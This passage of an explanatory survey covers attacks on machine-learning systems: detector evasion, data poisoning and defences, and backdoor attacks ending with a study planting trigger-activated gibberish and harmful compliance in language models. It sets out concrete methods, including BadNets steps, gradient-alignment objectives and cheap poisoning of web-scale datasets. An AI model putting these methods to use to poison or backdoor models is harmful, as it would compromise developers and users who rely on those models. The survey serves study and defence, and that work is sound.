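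Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reported the study in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their conference slides give about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022, and it is unclear why the two counts differ. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined only a small subset of the rest, so the 100 examples don't show how common deliberate evasion is.

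The sample may also have excluded the most successful attacks. A commercial detector of this type, described in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), blocks a page if it is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, lets the page through if its confidence is low, and sends cases in between to analysts. An optimised attack that lowered the confidence far enough would never reach the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they found no evidence of real attackers computing gradients but can't prove that none do.

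Unlike a malware file, a phishing page must look convincing to a person as well as evade the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while others were easy to recognise. Blurring a logo, for example, may get a page past the detector but make visitors suspicious.

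Simple methods also save time, which researchers often leave out when they measure the resources an attack needs. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

As with the attempts to fool ID.me, the crude tricks that already work deserve attention first, but criminals could still turn to optimisation. Nasr and colleagues argue that attackers have seldom used it because other methods were easier. They present Gmail as a case where optimisation was easier, because the model was public and the alternative was to write malware that could hide from an advanced scanner.

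### Defences and false alarms

The safest features for a detector are those an attacker can't change without giving up the attack. Ransomware has to encrypt files, for example, but it doesn't need any particular font or help text. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a detector of malicious PDFs that relied on whether a file contained font objects, a feature its developers could have recognised as easy to fake. Even essential behaviour may be hard to see in a file that its author has compressed or encrypted. Antivirus companies often treat compression and encryption as suspicious in themselves, at the risk of blocking legitimate programs that use them.

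A monotonic classifier prevents attackers from lowering a program's score by adding content to the program. If every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then the score g(x′) must be at least g(x). In the four-feature example, the designer could make the classifier monotonic by setting the two negative weights to zero. No amount of help text would then lower the ransomware's score below 5. However, a legitimate backup program with one encryption function, one unfamiliar connection, four pages of help text and two well-known components would score 5 instead of −3, and the detector would block it.

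Incer and colleagues tested monotonic classifiers on Windows malware in 2018. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the classifiers produced many false alarms and reduced the detection rate by 13% on average. They also took considerable manual work, because developers had to choose features that attackers would find hard to change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) also describes the loss of detection as significant. Monotonicity guarantees only that adding features cannot lower the score, so an attacker who can remove or disguise a suspicious feature can still lower it.

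Adversarial training has a better record, and *REPLICANT* calls it one of the few defences that have consistently worked in tests. For malware, the training examples should come from working programs, since a network trained on impossible feature lists may learn to resist attacks that nobody can carry out. But at 100 seconds each, altering all 17,625 malicious apps in the Android dataset once would take about 20 days on a single machine, and the developer would need to repeat the work as the model changed.

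The CERT Coordination Center recommends combining machine learning with signatures, rules and separate checks on the network. Layers help most when each can catch an attack that another has missed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The early ones block large-scale attacks, often without deep learning, and the system delays its response, so attackers get little feedback. Gmail's design also had several stages, but if the classifier that chose the scanner made a mistake, the specialised stage could be useless.

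Adding independent layers also increases false alarms. If each of four layers wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate files, and any one of them can block a file, together they block about 0.4%. A service that scans a million legitimate files a day would then block about 4,000 of them, instead of 1,000 with a single layer. Operators can raise each layer's threshold, but this lets more malware through. Draganovic and colleagues say that detectors miss many phishing pages because operators tune them to keep false alarms low.

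### Evasion and concept drift

A detector can also get worse without anyone trying to fool it. Developers adopt new libraries, phone operating systems introduce new permissions, and criminals write malware for new purposes, so the files the detector scans gradually become less like its training data. Researchers call this concept drift. It differs from evasion, in which someone alters a file to make the detector miss it.

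In an experiment, researchers can easily distinguish an adversarial example from drift, the change in malware over time, by showing that the detector catches the original file and misses the altered one. Investigators who find malware in the wild seldom have an earlier version to compare. Pierazzi and colleagues kept drift out of their Android test by randomly dividing the apps between training and testing. If they had trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, they could not have told whether the detector failed because of their alterations or because the newer malware was different.

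*EMBER2024* (2025), a public dataset of more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files in six formats, supports research on both problems. It includes a challenge set of evasive malware, and its creators also studied newly emerging malware families. A detector's failure on either group does not show whether someone rewrote a program to avoid detection or just wrote a new one.

Retraining on recent files is the usual remedy for drift, and earlier research found that DREBIN performed as well as the best Android detectors if it was retrained often. But up-to-date data alone does not prevent evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded DREBIN even when its training data came from the same period as the test apps. An attacker can also repeat the attack against each new version, and retraining gives attackers a chance to submit poisoned samples to sharing services such as VirusTotal.

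## Data poisoning: changing what a model learns from

An attacker who submits files to a sharing service such as VirusTotal may want to influence the next detector that a vendor trains, and may not care whether the current one catches the files. Changing training data for this purpose is data poisoning, a term that Vassilev and colleagues use broadly to cover every attack at the training stage.

### A problem with two levels

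When an attacker makes an adversarial example, the weights θ stay fixed. In poisoning, the weights depend on what the attacker puts into the training data, so the attacker has to

choose P to minimise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, x, y) over C and P together.

C is the clean training data, P is the poisoned data, and A is a loss that is low when the attacker succeeds. The developer solves the inner problem, which is ordinary training. The attacker solves the outer problem, choosing P by predicting how each choice would affect training. In adversarial training, by contrast, the attack is the inner problem and training is the outer one.

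Nobody can solve the outer problem exactly for a deep network. The attacker would have to compute how each pixel in P affects every update of a long training run, and would have to guess the random starting weights and the order of the batches. The practical attacks below all replace this calculation with one that takes less computation.

### Lowering accuracy or changing one answer

In availability poisoning, the attacker wants the model to do badly on everything, so A is minus the average loss on ordinary inputs. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Nelson and colleagues later attacked spam filters by sending spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate emails. Availability poisoning is fairly easy to notice because the model's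 accuracy on test data falls.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses an input x₀ and a wrong label t, and A is L(θ*, x₀, t). The attacker does not alter x₀ when the model is used. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner. The attacker changes a few of the training images so that the scanner will pass one particular bag. The scanner performs normally in testing and on everyone else's luggage.

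Subpopulation poisoning falls between these two, since the attacker targets a whole group of similar inputs. Poisoning can also plant a trigger, which makes it a backdoor attack. Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference.

### Wrong labels

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training items the wrong labels. To cause one specific error, the attacker can add several copies of x₀ labelled t, which the model will probably learn. Lowering overall accuracy by flipping labels at random may require changing a large share of the labels. Choosing which labels to flip can be more effective. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that cause the most errors.

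Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how much more an attacker gains by also adjusting the item itself. A support vector machine is a simpler classifier than a deep network. It separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, and the training points near or beyond that margin determine where the boundary lies. The attack has four steps:

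1. Copy an item from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the classifier with this item included.
3. Compute how the error on a separate set of examples would change if the item moved slightly, and move it in the direction that raises the error most.
4. Retrain and repeat until the error stops rising.

For this kind of classifier, moving one training point slightly usually changes the solution smoothly, so the attacker can calculate the gradient in step 3 directly, which makes the two-level problem manageable.

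Biggio and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, using 100 training images. In the runs they showed, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack gradually straightened the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 until it looked more like a 1. The attacker knew all the training data, which is unrealistic, and one image in 100 is a far larger share than most attackers could poison in a modern dataset.

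### Clean labels and feature collision

Flipping labels works only if the attacker controls the labelling, and a person checking the data can spot the wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned item has a label that looks correct. An attacker could put poisoned pictures on a website and wait for a program to collect them as training data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method that researchers call feature collision. Let f(x) be the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, x₀ the target image, and b an innocent "base" image from the class that the attacker wants the model to report. The poison is the image p that minimises

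‖f(p) − f(x₀)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

The first term pulls p towards the target in the network's features, the second keeps p close to the base image in its pixels, and the constant β sets the balance between them. Suppose the target x₀ shows a fish and the base image b shows a dog. A person sees p as a dog and labels it "dog", but the network's features place it near the fish. When the developer trains on p, the decision boundary has to move to put p on the dog side, which usually puts the nearby fish on that side too.

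In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed and retrained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. They repeated the attack with 1,099 different targets, adding one poisoned image each time, and it always succeeded. Average accuracy on the other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions strongly favored the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and the training set had only 1,801 images, so the classifier could fit every training image exactly, including the poisoned one.

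The attack is much harder when the developer retrains every layer. Retraining can change the early layers so that the poisoned image no longer resembles the target, and the boundary hardly moves. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded in up to 60% of attempts.

### Gradient alignment

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on a network trained from scratch. They started from the obvious attack of adding x₀ with the label t. During training, that item would contribute the gradient ∇L(θ, x₀, t), and each step against this gradient would make the model more likely to answer t. An attacker who can't add the mislabelled item can still make small changes to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. Their attack minimises

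1 − cos(∇L(θ, x₀, t), Σᵢ ∇L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)),

where each xᵢ is an image of class t, each δᵢ is a perturbation within an L∞ limit, and cos is the cosine similarity. When the developer's training lowers the loss on these images, it also lowers the attacker's loss on x₀.

The gradients change throughout training, but Geiping and colleagues computed the perturbations with one fixed set of pretrained weights and found that they still worked on new networks with different random starting weights. The developer's random crops and flips were a bigger obstacle, cutting the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. When the researchers included the same crops and flips in the optimisation, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

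On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, changing 0.05% of the images by up to 8 brightness steps caused the error the attacker chose in 80% of attempts. Computing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor. The researchers estimated that an earlier method, which simulates a few training steps ahead, would have taken more than 500 days. They also tried one target on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing the model's design. With changes of up to 32 brightness steps, the wrong label ranked first in one run out of five and in the top five in every run.

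### How poison gets into large datasets

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that the picture at a listed address can change before a user downloads it. An attacker can buy a website's expired domain name and serve any picture at that address. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

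Their second attack targets datasets built from regular snapshots of sites anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Moderators usually remove a malicious edit quickly, but an attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach a page can make the edit just beforehand, and the snapshot will keep it permanently. Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and said they knew of no real attack of either kind.

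The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list were cruder. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users had taught it to post abuse. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that it would let their later messages through. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, which caused that family to be misclassified.

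Tay is the weakest of these examples. According to press reports at the time, in some of its worst posts it was repeating users' words at their request, which requires no learning.

All three systems kept learning from data that arrived after their release. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) had already identified classifiers that developers retrain on data collected during use as natural targets for poisoning. An outsider can rarely access a finished training set, but anyone can send an email or upload a file that such a system will train on. The attacker can also watch how the updated system behaves and adjust the next batch. Attackers have neither opportunity if the developer trains the model only once, on data collected before anyone knew what the model was for.

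Federated learning gives participants an even more direct way to alter the model, because they send the server changes to the weights instead of training examples. If the server averages the updates from 100 participants, a malicious participant can multiply the change it wants by 100, and the average will contain that change in full. Servers can discard updates that are very large or otherwise unusual, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers can get around these rules by optimising their updates to look normal. An attacker usually needs to control a large share of the participants to lower the shared model's overall accuracy.

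### How strong the attacks are

In a survey of 28 organisations, poisoning was the most feared attack on machine learning. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested whether the published attacks justified this fear. They reproduced each attack under roughly its original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision, one of these attacks, initially succeeded in 92% of attempts. When the developer used a standard optimiser and random crops and flips, success fell to 51%. Flipping the target image left to right reduced it to 7%.

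The result for flipped images matters for face recognition and driving, where a camera never records a person or a car in exactly the same way twice. An attack that works on one stored picture may therefore fail on the real object. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some "clean-label" images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

They then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack, including a limit of 8/255 on changes to each image. The table gives success rates for three of the attacks. Bullseye polytope refines feature collision by surrounding the target with several poisoned images. "Known" means the attacker had the pretrained network the developer used, and "unknown" means the developer used a different one.

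| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer, known | TinyImageNet, last layer, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient alignment | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

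An attacker who knows the pretrained network can therefore achieve a high success rate. This is a realistic threat because many developers fine-tune the same few public models. Without that knowledge, success rates are around 10% or lower. The benchmark also casts doubt on the usual practice of stating an attacker's budget as a share of the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates changed with no consistent pattern. Researchers who planted triggers in language models have likewise found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

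Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success rates hide large differences between targets. They used gradient alignment to try to make networks misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes, training eight new networks for each combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 combinations succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The average is much higher than the benchmark's 26%, partly because their attacker knew the network's design, while the benchmark averages over three designs.

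To explain the differences, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and recorded how often they classified each test picture correctly during training. Pictures that the networks classified correctly from early on were harder to poison. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 pictures classified most consistently and 93.83% on the 50 classified least consistently. A picture whose label keeps changing during training is already close to a boundary, so a small change is enough to get it misclassified. Success also depended on which wrong class the attacker wanted. Ships, for example, were much easier to turn into some classes than into others.

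A clean network usually gets some of the least steady pictures wrong anyway, so an attacker gains less from poisoning them than the success rate implies. For randomly chosen pictures, the correlation between steadiness and the success of gradient alignment was only −0.144, so the measure separates extreme cases but predicts little about ordinary ones. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, where the least steady pictures were often the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class.

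Success also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. With 1% poisoned, attacks on dogs succeeded over 96% of the time for both steady and unsteady pictures. With 0.1% poisoned, they succeeded 26% of the time for steady pictures and 66% for unsteady ones.

### Checking where data came from

The first defence is to control what enters the training set. A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash of each picture, which is a short code that changes if the picture does. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then reject pictures that no longer match their hashes. Carlini and colleagues supplied software for such checks to the most popular download tool. To stop edits timed just before a snapshot, they suggested visiting pages in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to reverse them.

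A hash check shows only whether a picture has changed since someone listed it, so it misses pictures that were poisoned from the start. It also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing by a website. Systems that learn from emails or submitted files have no original version to compare against.

### Filtering

Filters are meant to remove poisoned items before training. One early method trains the model with and without each item, and rejects items that lower its accuracy. This can work against availability poisoning, but not against a targeted attack that barely affects accuracy. Other filters look for outliers. Geiping and colleagues found that these did little better than guessing at detecting images poisoned by gradient alignment, because the poisoned images were distributed much like clean ones.

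*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a filter that compares each picture's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. It removes a picture labelled "frog" if most of those neighbours are labelled "plane". This suits feature collision, where the attacker deliberately places pictures of frogs among those of planes in feature space.

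People are bad at spotting poisoned images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. This undermines defences that need a set of images known to be clean. One such defence did worse than chance when a single poisoned image got into its set of 100.

SAGE needs only a few checked examples, but some of them must be confirmed as poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 test, Han and colleagues gave it two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. A separately trained network measures how similar every other training image is to these 22, and SAGE removes an image if the poisoned examples account for at least half of the total similarity weight. Against three targeted attacks with 500 poisoned images each, SAGE found at least 480 on average while removing no more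 than 2% of the dataset. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. In one setting, another filter, EPIC, also held the gradient alignment attack to a 5% success rate, but it removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, compared with about 900 for SAGE.

The fall in attack success may overstate the effect of filtering. In one gradient-alignment test, Deep k-NN removed on average only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success fell from 75% to 10% and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing so few images should not cause either drop, which suggests that the defended and undefended models were trained differently. The number of poisoned images found is firmer evidence, and SAGE is far ahead by that measure.

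SAGE also needs two known examples of the attack, and finding them is the hard part of dealing with a new one. On TinyImageNet it found only about half of the poisoned images, but removing them still reduced the attack's successes from six in 20 trials to two. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about SAGE could try to make poisoned images less similar to one another.

### Training methods and certificates

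Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training, so it also limits what a few poisoned items can do. But Geiping and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy too much. On CIFAR-10, getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Partitioned training provides a proof. The developer divides the training data into many separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. An inserted item falls into a single part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then r poisoned items can't change the answer as long as

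n₁ − r > n₂ + r.

If 150 of 250 models vote "dog" and 60 vote "cat", up to 44 poisoned items cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. The certificate therefore covers attacks not yet invented, as randomised smoothing does for adversarial examples.

The method's weakness is that each model learns from very little data. If a developer splits CIFAR-10 into 250 parts, each model trains on 200 images. Levine and Feizi, who introduced the method in 2020, could certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine inserted images, but the benchmark attacks use 500. Jagielski and colleagues proved that no defence against subpopulation poisoning can work in every case.

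### Cloaking one's own pictures

Some people change their own pictures to interfere with models that others may train on them. Fawkes, which Shan and colleagues released in 2020, makes small changes to a person's photographs before the person posts them. If a company trains a face recognition model on these photographs, the model learns to link the person's name with the wrong features and should then fail to recognise an ordinary photograph of them. Glaze, from the same research group, alters artists' pictures so that an image generator fine-tuned on them learns a different style.

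Fawkes is poisoning, because the user changes training data so that the model learns something the user wants. As in clean-label targeted poisoning, the labels are correct and nobody alters the later photographs. But the user wants the model to fail on every later photograph of them, not on one picture chosen in advance, so the method is closer to subpopulation poisoning. Geiping and colleagues list concealing users as a possible goal of poisoning, separately from the targeted attacks they study. The user owns the pictures and has a good reason to change them, which affects whether the act is justified but not how it works. Calling every poisoner an attacker would misdescribe these users, so it makes sense to use "poisoning" without implying blame.

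Two variants are harder to classify. If a face recognition system enrols someone from a cloaked photograph without retraining its network, the stored record is wrong but the model is unchanged. The effect on the user is the same, but a defence that filters training data would not screen the photograph. If the system instead uses the cloaked photograph to search for the person, the cloak is an adversarial example used for dodging.

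Nightshade, another tool for artists, alters pictures so that a generator trained on enough of them produces, for example, cats when a user asks for dogs. While Glaze protects one artist's style, Nightshade damages the model for everyone who uses the targeted word, in the hope that developers will stop collecting pictures without permission. The attack is closer to availability poisoning, though it affects only some requests.

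Cloaking, like other ways of avoiding face recognition, doesn't stop a company from keeping the photographs. In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that this gives the company a lasting advantage, because it can wait for a better model and then train it on the saved photographs.

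## Backdoors: hidden behaviour planted in a model

In targeted poisoning without a trigger, the attacker has to choose before training which inputs the model will get wrong. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose them after training, because the model gives the attacker's answer whenever an input contains the trigger, such as a sticker, a pair of sunglasses or a phrase.

A backdoored model F meets two conditions. Let x be an ordinary input with correct label y, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the attacker's label. Then for nearly every x,

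F(x) = y and F(T(x)) = t.

The first condition keeps the owner from noticing anything wrong, and the second is what the attacker wants. Some triggers work only on inputs from certain classes, but Gao and colleagues found that most research deals with triggers that work on any input.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy measures the first condition, and researchers compare it with the clean accuracy of a model trained without a backdoor. The attack success rate, which measures the second, is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns the attacker's label. It should exclude inputs that already belong to that class.

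The figures below come from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the papers that started research on backdoors in deep networks. The digit classifier classifies each marked digit as the next one up, and the road-sign models classify marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
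| Digits, bright mark in a corner | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Road signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Road signs, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Road signs, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A normal test set is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because it contains almost no inputs with the trigger. If one ordinary photograph in a million happened to contain the trigger, a test set of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, the developer would see only one extra error. The backdoor with the bomb trigger did lower accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, but a buyer would have no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

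### How BadNets plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model for a customer, who specifies the network's design and checks its accuracy on private test data. The attacker can't add a separate trigger detector to the network, so the ordinary weights have to do that job as well. For the digits, the attack works as follows:

1. Choose a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images.
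2. Pick some training images at random and stamp the trigger on copies of them.
3. Give the copies the attacker's label.
4. Train the network as usual on the original images and the stamped copies together.

Both kinds of image contribute to the loss, so gradient descent lowers the errors on both. The network can't learn the labels on the stamped copies from the shape of the digit alone, because the same shapes appear elsewhere with their true labels, so it has to use the pixel. Gu and colleagues found filters in the trained network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. The attack worked even when stamped copies made up only 10% of the training data.

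For road signs, they used 8,612 American traffic images and a detector that sorts signs into stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted each trigger onto the sign at about the size of a Post-it note. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This is much weaker evidence than the road tests of adversarial signs, since they took only one photograph and did not test from a moving car.

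A backdoor can also survive when someone adapts the model to a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs. The new model got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of those with the yellow square. The trigger still caused extra errors, but the attacker could no longer choose the wrong answer, because the Swedish task had different classes. Multiplying the weights into the trigger-sensitive units by 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the square and 68.3% on ordinary signs.

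The trigger for a driving system can be a particular combination of the positions and speeds of nearby cars, rather than an object on a sign. Gao and colleagues describe such an attack on a controller for automated vehicles. In a traffic simulator, the trigger made the controller cause a crash or congestion.

### Six ways in

Gao and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by how the attacker gets access.

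| Route | What the attacker does | What helps or limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Tampers with training software or a package it depends on | Needs no access to the data or the model, and may reach the most victims |
| Outsourced training | Trains a customer's model and returns it with a backdoor | Controls everything, and can also train the model to evade known detectors |
| Pretrained models | Publishes a backdoored model for others to adapt | Usually doesn't know the user's task or labels |
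| Data collection | Gets poisoned items into somebody's training set | Doesn't control training, and often can't choose the labels |
| Collaborative learning | Joins federated training and sends malicious updates | Benefits from the server's inability to see participants' data |
| After deployment | Changes the weights of a running model | Escapes any inspection carried out before release |

The last route can exploit rowhammer, a hardware fault in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. An attacker who shares a server with the model can use this to change its weights without write permission. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack from the same year that needs to flip only one bit.

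### Sunglasses, stickers and earrings

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied attacks on face recognition through data collection. The attacker, who might be an insider, can add a few pictures to the training data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people and trained a network from scratch. Without poisoning, the network recognised 97.83% of ordinary test pictures.

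The smallest attack added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data under another person's name. In all ten trials, the network then gave that name to the original photograph and to new noisy versions of it, while clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. This is close to targeted poisoning, since the "trigger" is a particular photograph. Purple sunglasses, a trigger that anybody can wear, required more poisoned images. With 57 of these images, about 90% of faces wearing the sunglasses matched the target.

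The attacker can make the glasses faint in the training pictures, which a person might inspect, and wear them normally later. With 57 images, this still worked for the purple sunglasses, but large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7.25% of the time. With 577 images, every pair tested succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real glasses, from five angles each. They tested each person on a model that had not been trained on that person's face. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned training images were enough for the model to identify two of the five people as the target in every photograph, but even 200 were not enough for the other three. Reading glasses worked less well, though with 80 poisoned images the model identified each person as the target in at least one of their five photographs.

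Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven objects as triggers: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with and without the triggers, then fine-tuned three pretrained networks on data that was 25% poisoned. Six of the triggers succeeded in 81% to 100% of pictures, depending on the object and network, while earrings succeeded in 58% to 85%.

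Earrings did worse because people wear them away from the middle of the face, which face recognition networks mostly rely on. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings there, the success rate in one network rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered the success rate. The backdoors were also easier to notice than in the earlier study. On one network, most triggers lowered clean accuracy from 100% to between 90% and 94%, and earrings lowered it to 63%.

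With about 428 clean training pictures, a poisoned share of 25% means roughly 143 poisoned ones. That number is within the range of Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments, although the share is much higher. Both studies used networks that choose from a fixed list of people, so neither shows how well a trigger that a person wears would work on a system that compares a face with a stored record.

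### Harmless files that protect malware

Malware writers who submit files as training data can't choose the labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, avoided this problem by putting the trigger in harmless programs. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs as harmless, and a detector trained on the programs learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless file. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware to get it past the detector.

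The trigger is a combination of feature values, such as particular section sizes in a program file. Severi and colleagues chose it using SHAP, which divides a model's score for a file among the file's features. Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows whether it generally pushes the score towards "harmless" or "malicious", and how strongly. The attacker can pick features that already push strongly towards "harmless", or ones with so little influence either way that a few poisoned files can outweigh the existing evidence. The attacker takes the values from real files so that they remain plausible. Severi and colleagues report high success rates on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps, and built a tool that adds the trigger to a Windows program without breaking it.

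The trigger protects any malware that contains it, which makes the backdoor easier to find. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested the stealthiest version of the attack against MNTD, a detector trained on many examples of backdoored and clean models to tell them apart. MNTD scored 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means that given one model of each kind, it would rank the backdoored one as more suspicious about 92% of the time.

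Yang and colleagues reasoned that criminals have little interest in protecting anyone else's malware. Their trigger is a mask m that switches on chosen features of an app, and they choose it to minimise

λ₁·L(own malware + m, harmless) + λ₂·L(other malware + m, malicious) + λ₃·L(harmless apps + m, harmless) + λ₄·‖m‖₁.

Each L is the loss for the label the attacker wants, the last term keeps the trigger small, and the λs weight the terms. Programs by the same author tend to be similar, so the trigger can work in combination with features that the attacker's own malware already shares. The best trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, so the method alternates between improving one and improving the other.

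They tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. They report that it protected the chosen family from detection, had much less effect on other malware, and evaded MNTD and three other defences. They built the trigger from code in harmless apps so that the modified apps would still work. The side effects of that code made the backdoor slightly easier to detect, though MNTD still failed to flag it.

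### 250 documents in a language model

Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

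The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and the successful attacks ended above 200. Because the researchers tried only three quantities of documents, the number needed could still differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5, which is small compared with the more than twentyfold difference in training text.

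They found the same pattern for two other behaviours. They planted the first, switching from English to German, by continuing the training of an existing model. They planted the second, obeying harmful requests, while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the second, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because an attacker has more places to put the same number of documents. That follows if the pattern continues, but their main experiment included no models larger than 13 billion parameters. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Gibberish is easy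 to teach and does limited harm. A more complex behaviour, such as sabotaging code only in certain projects, might need many more documents.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

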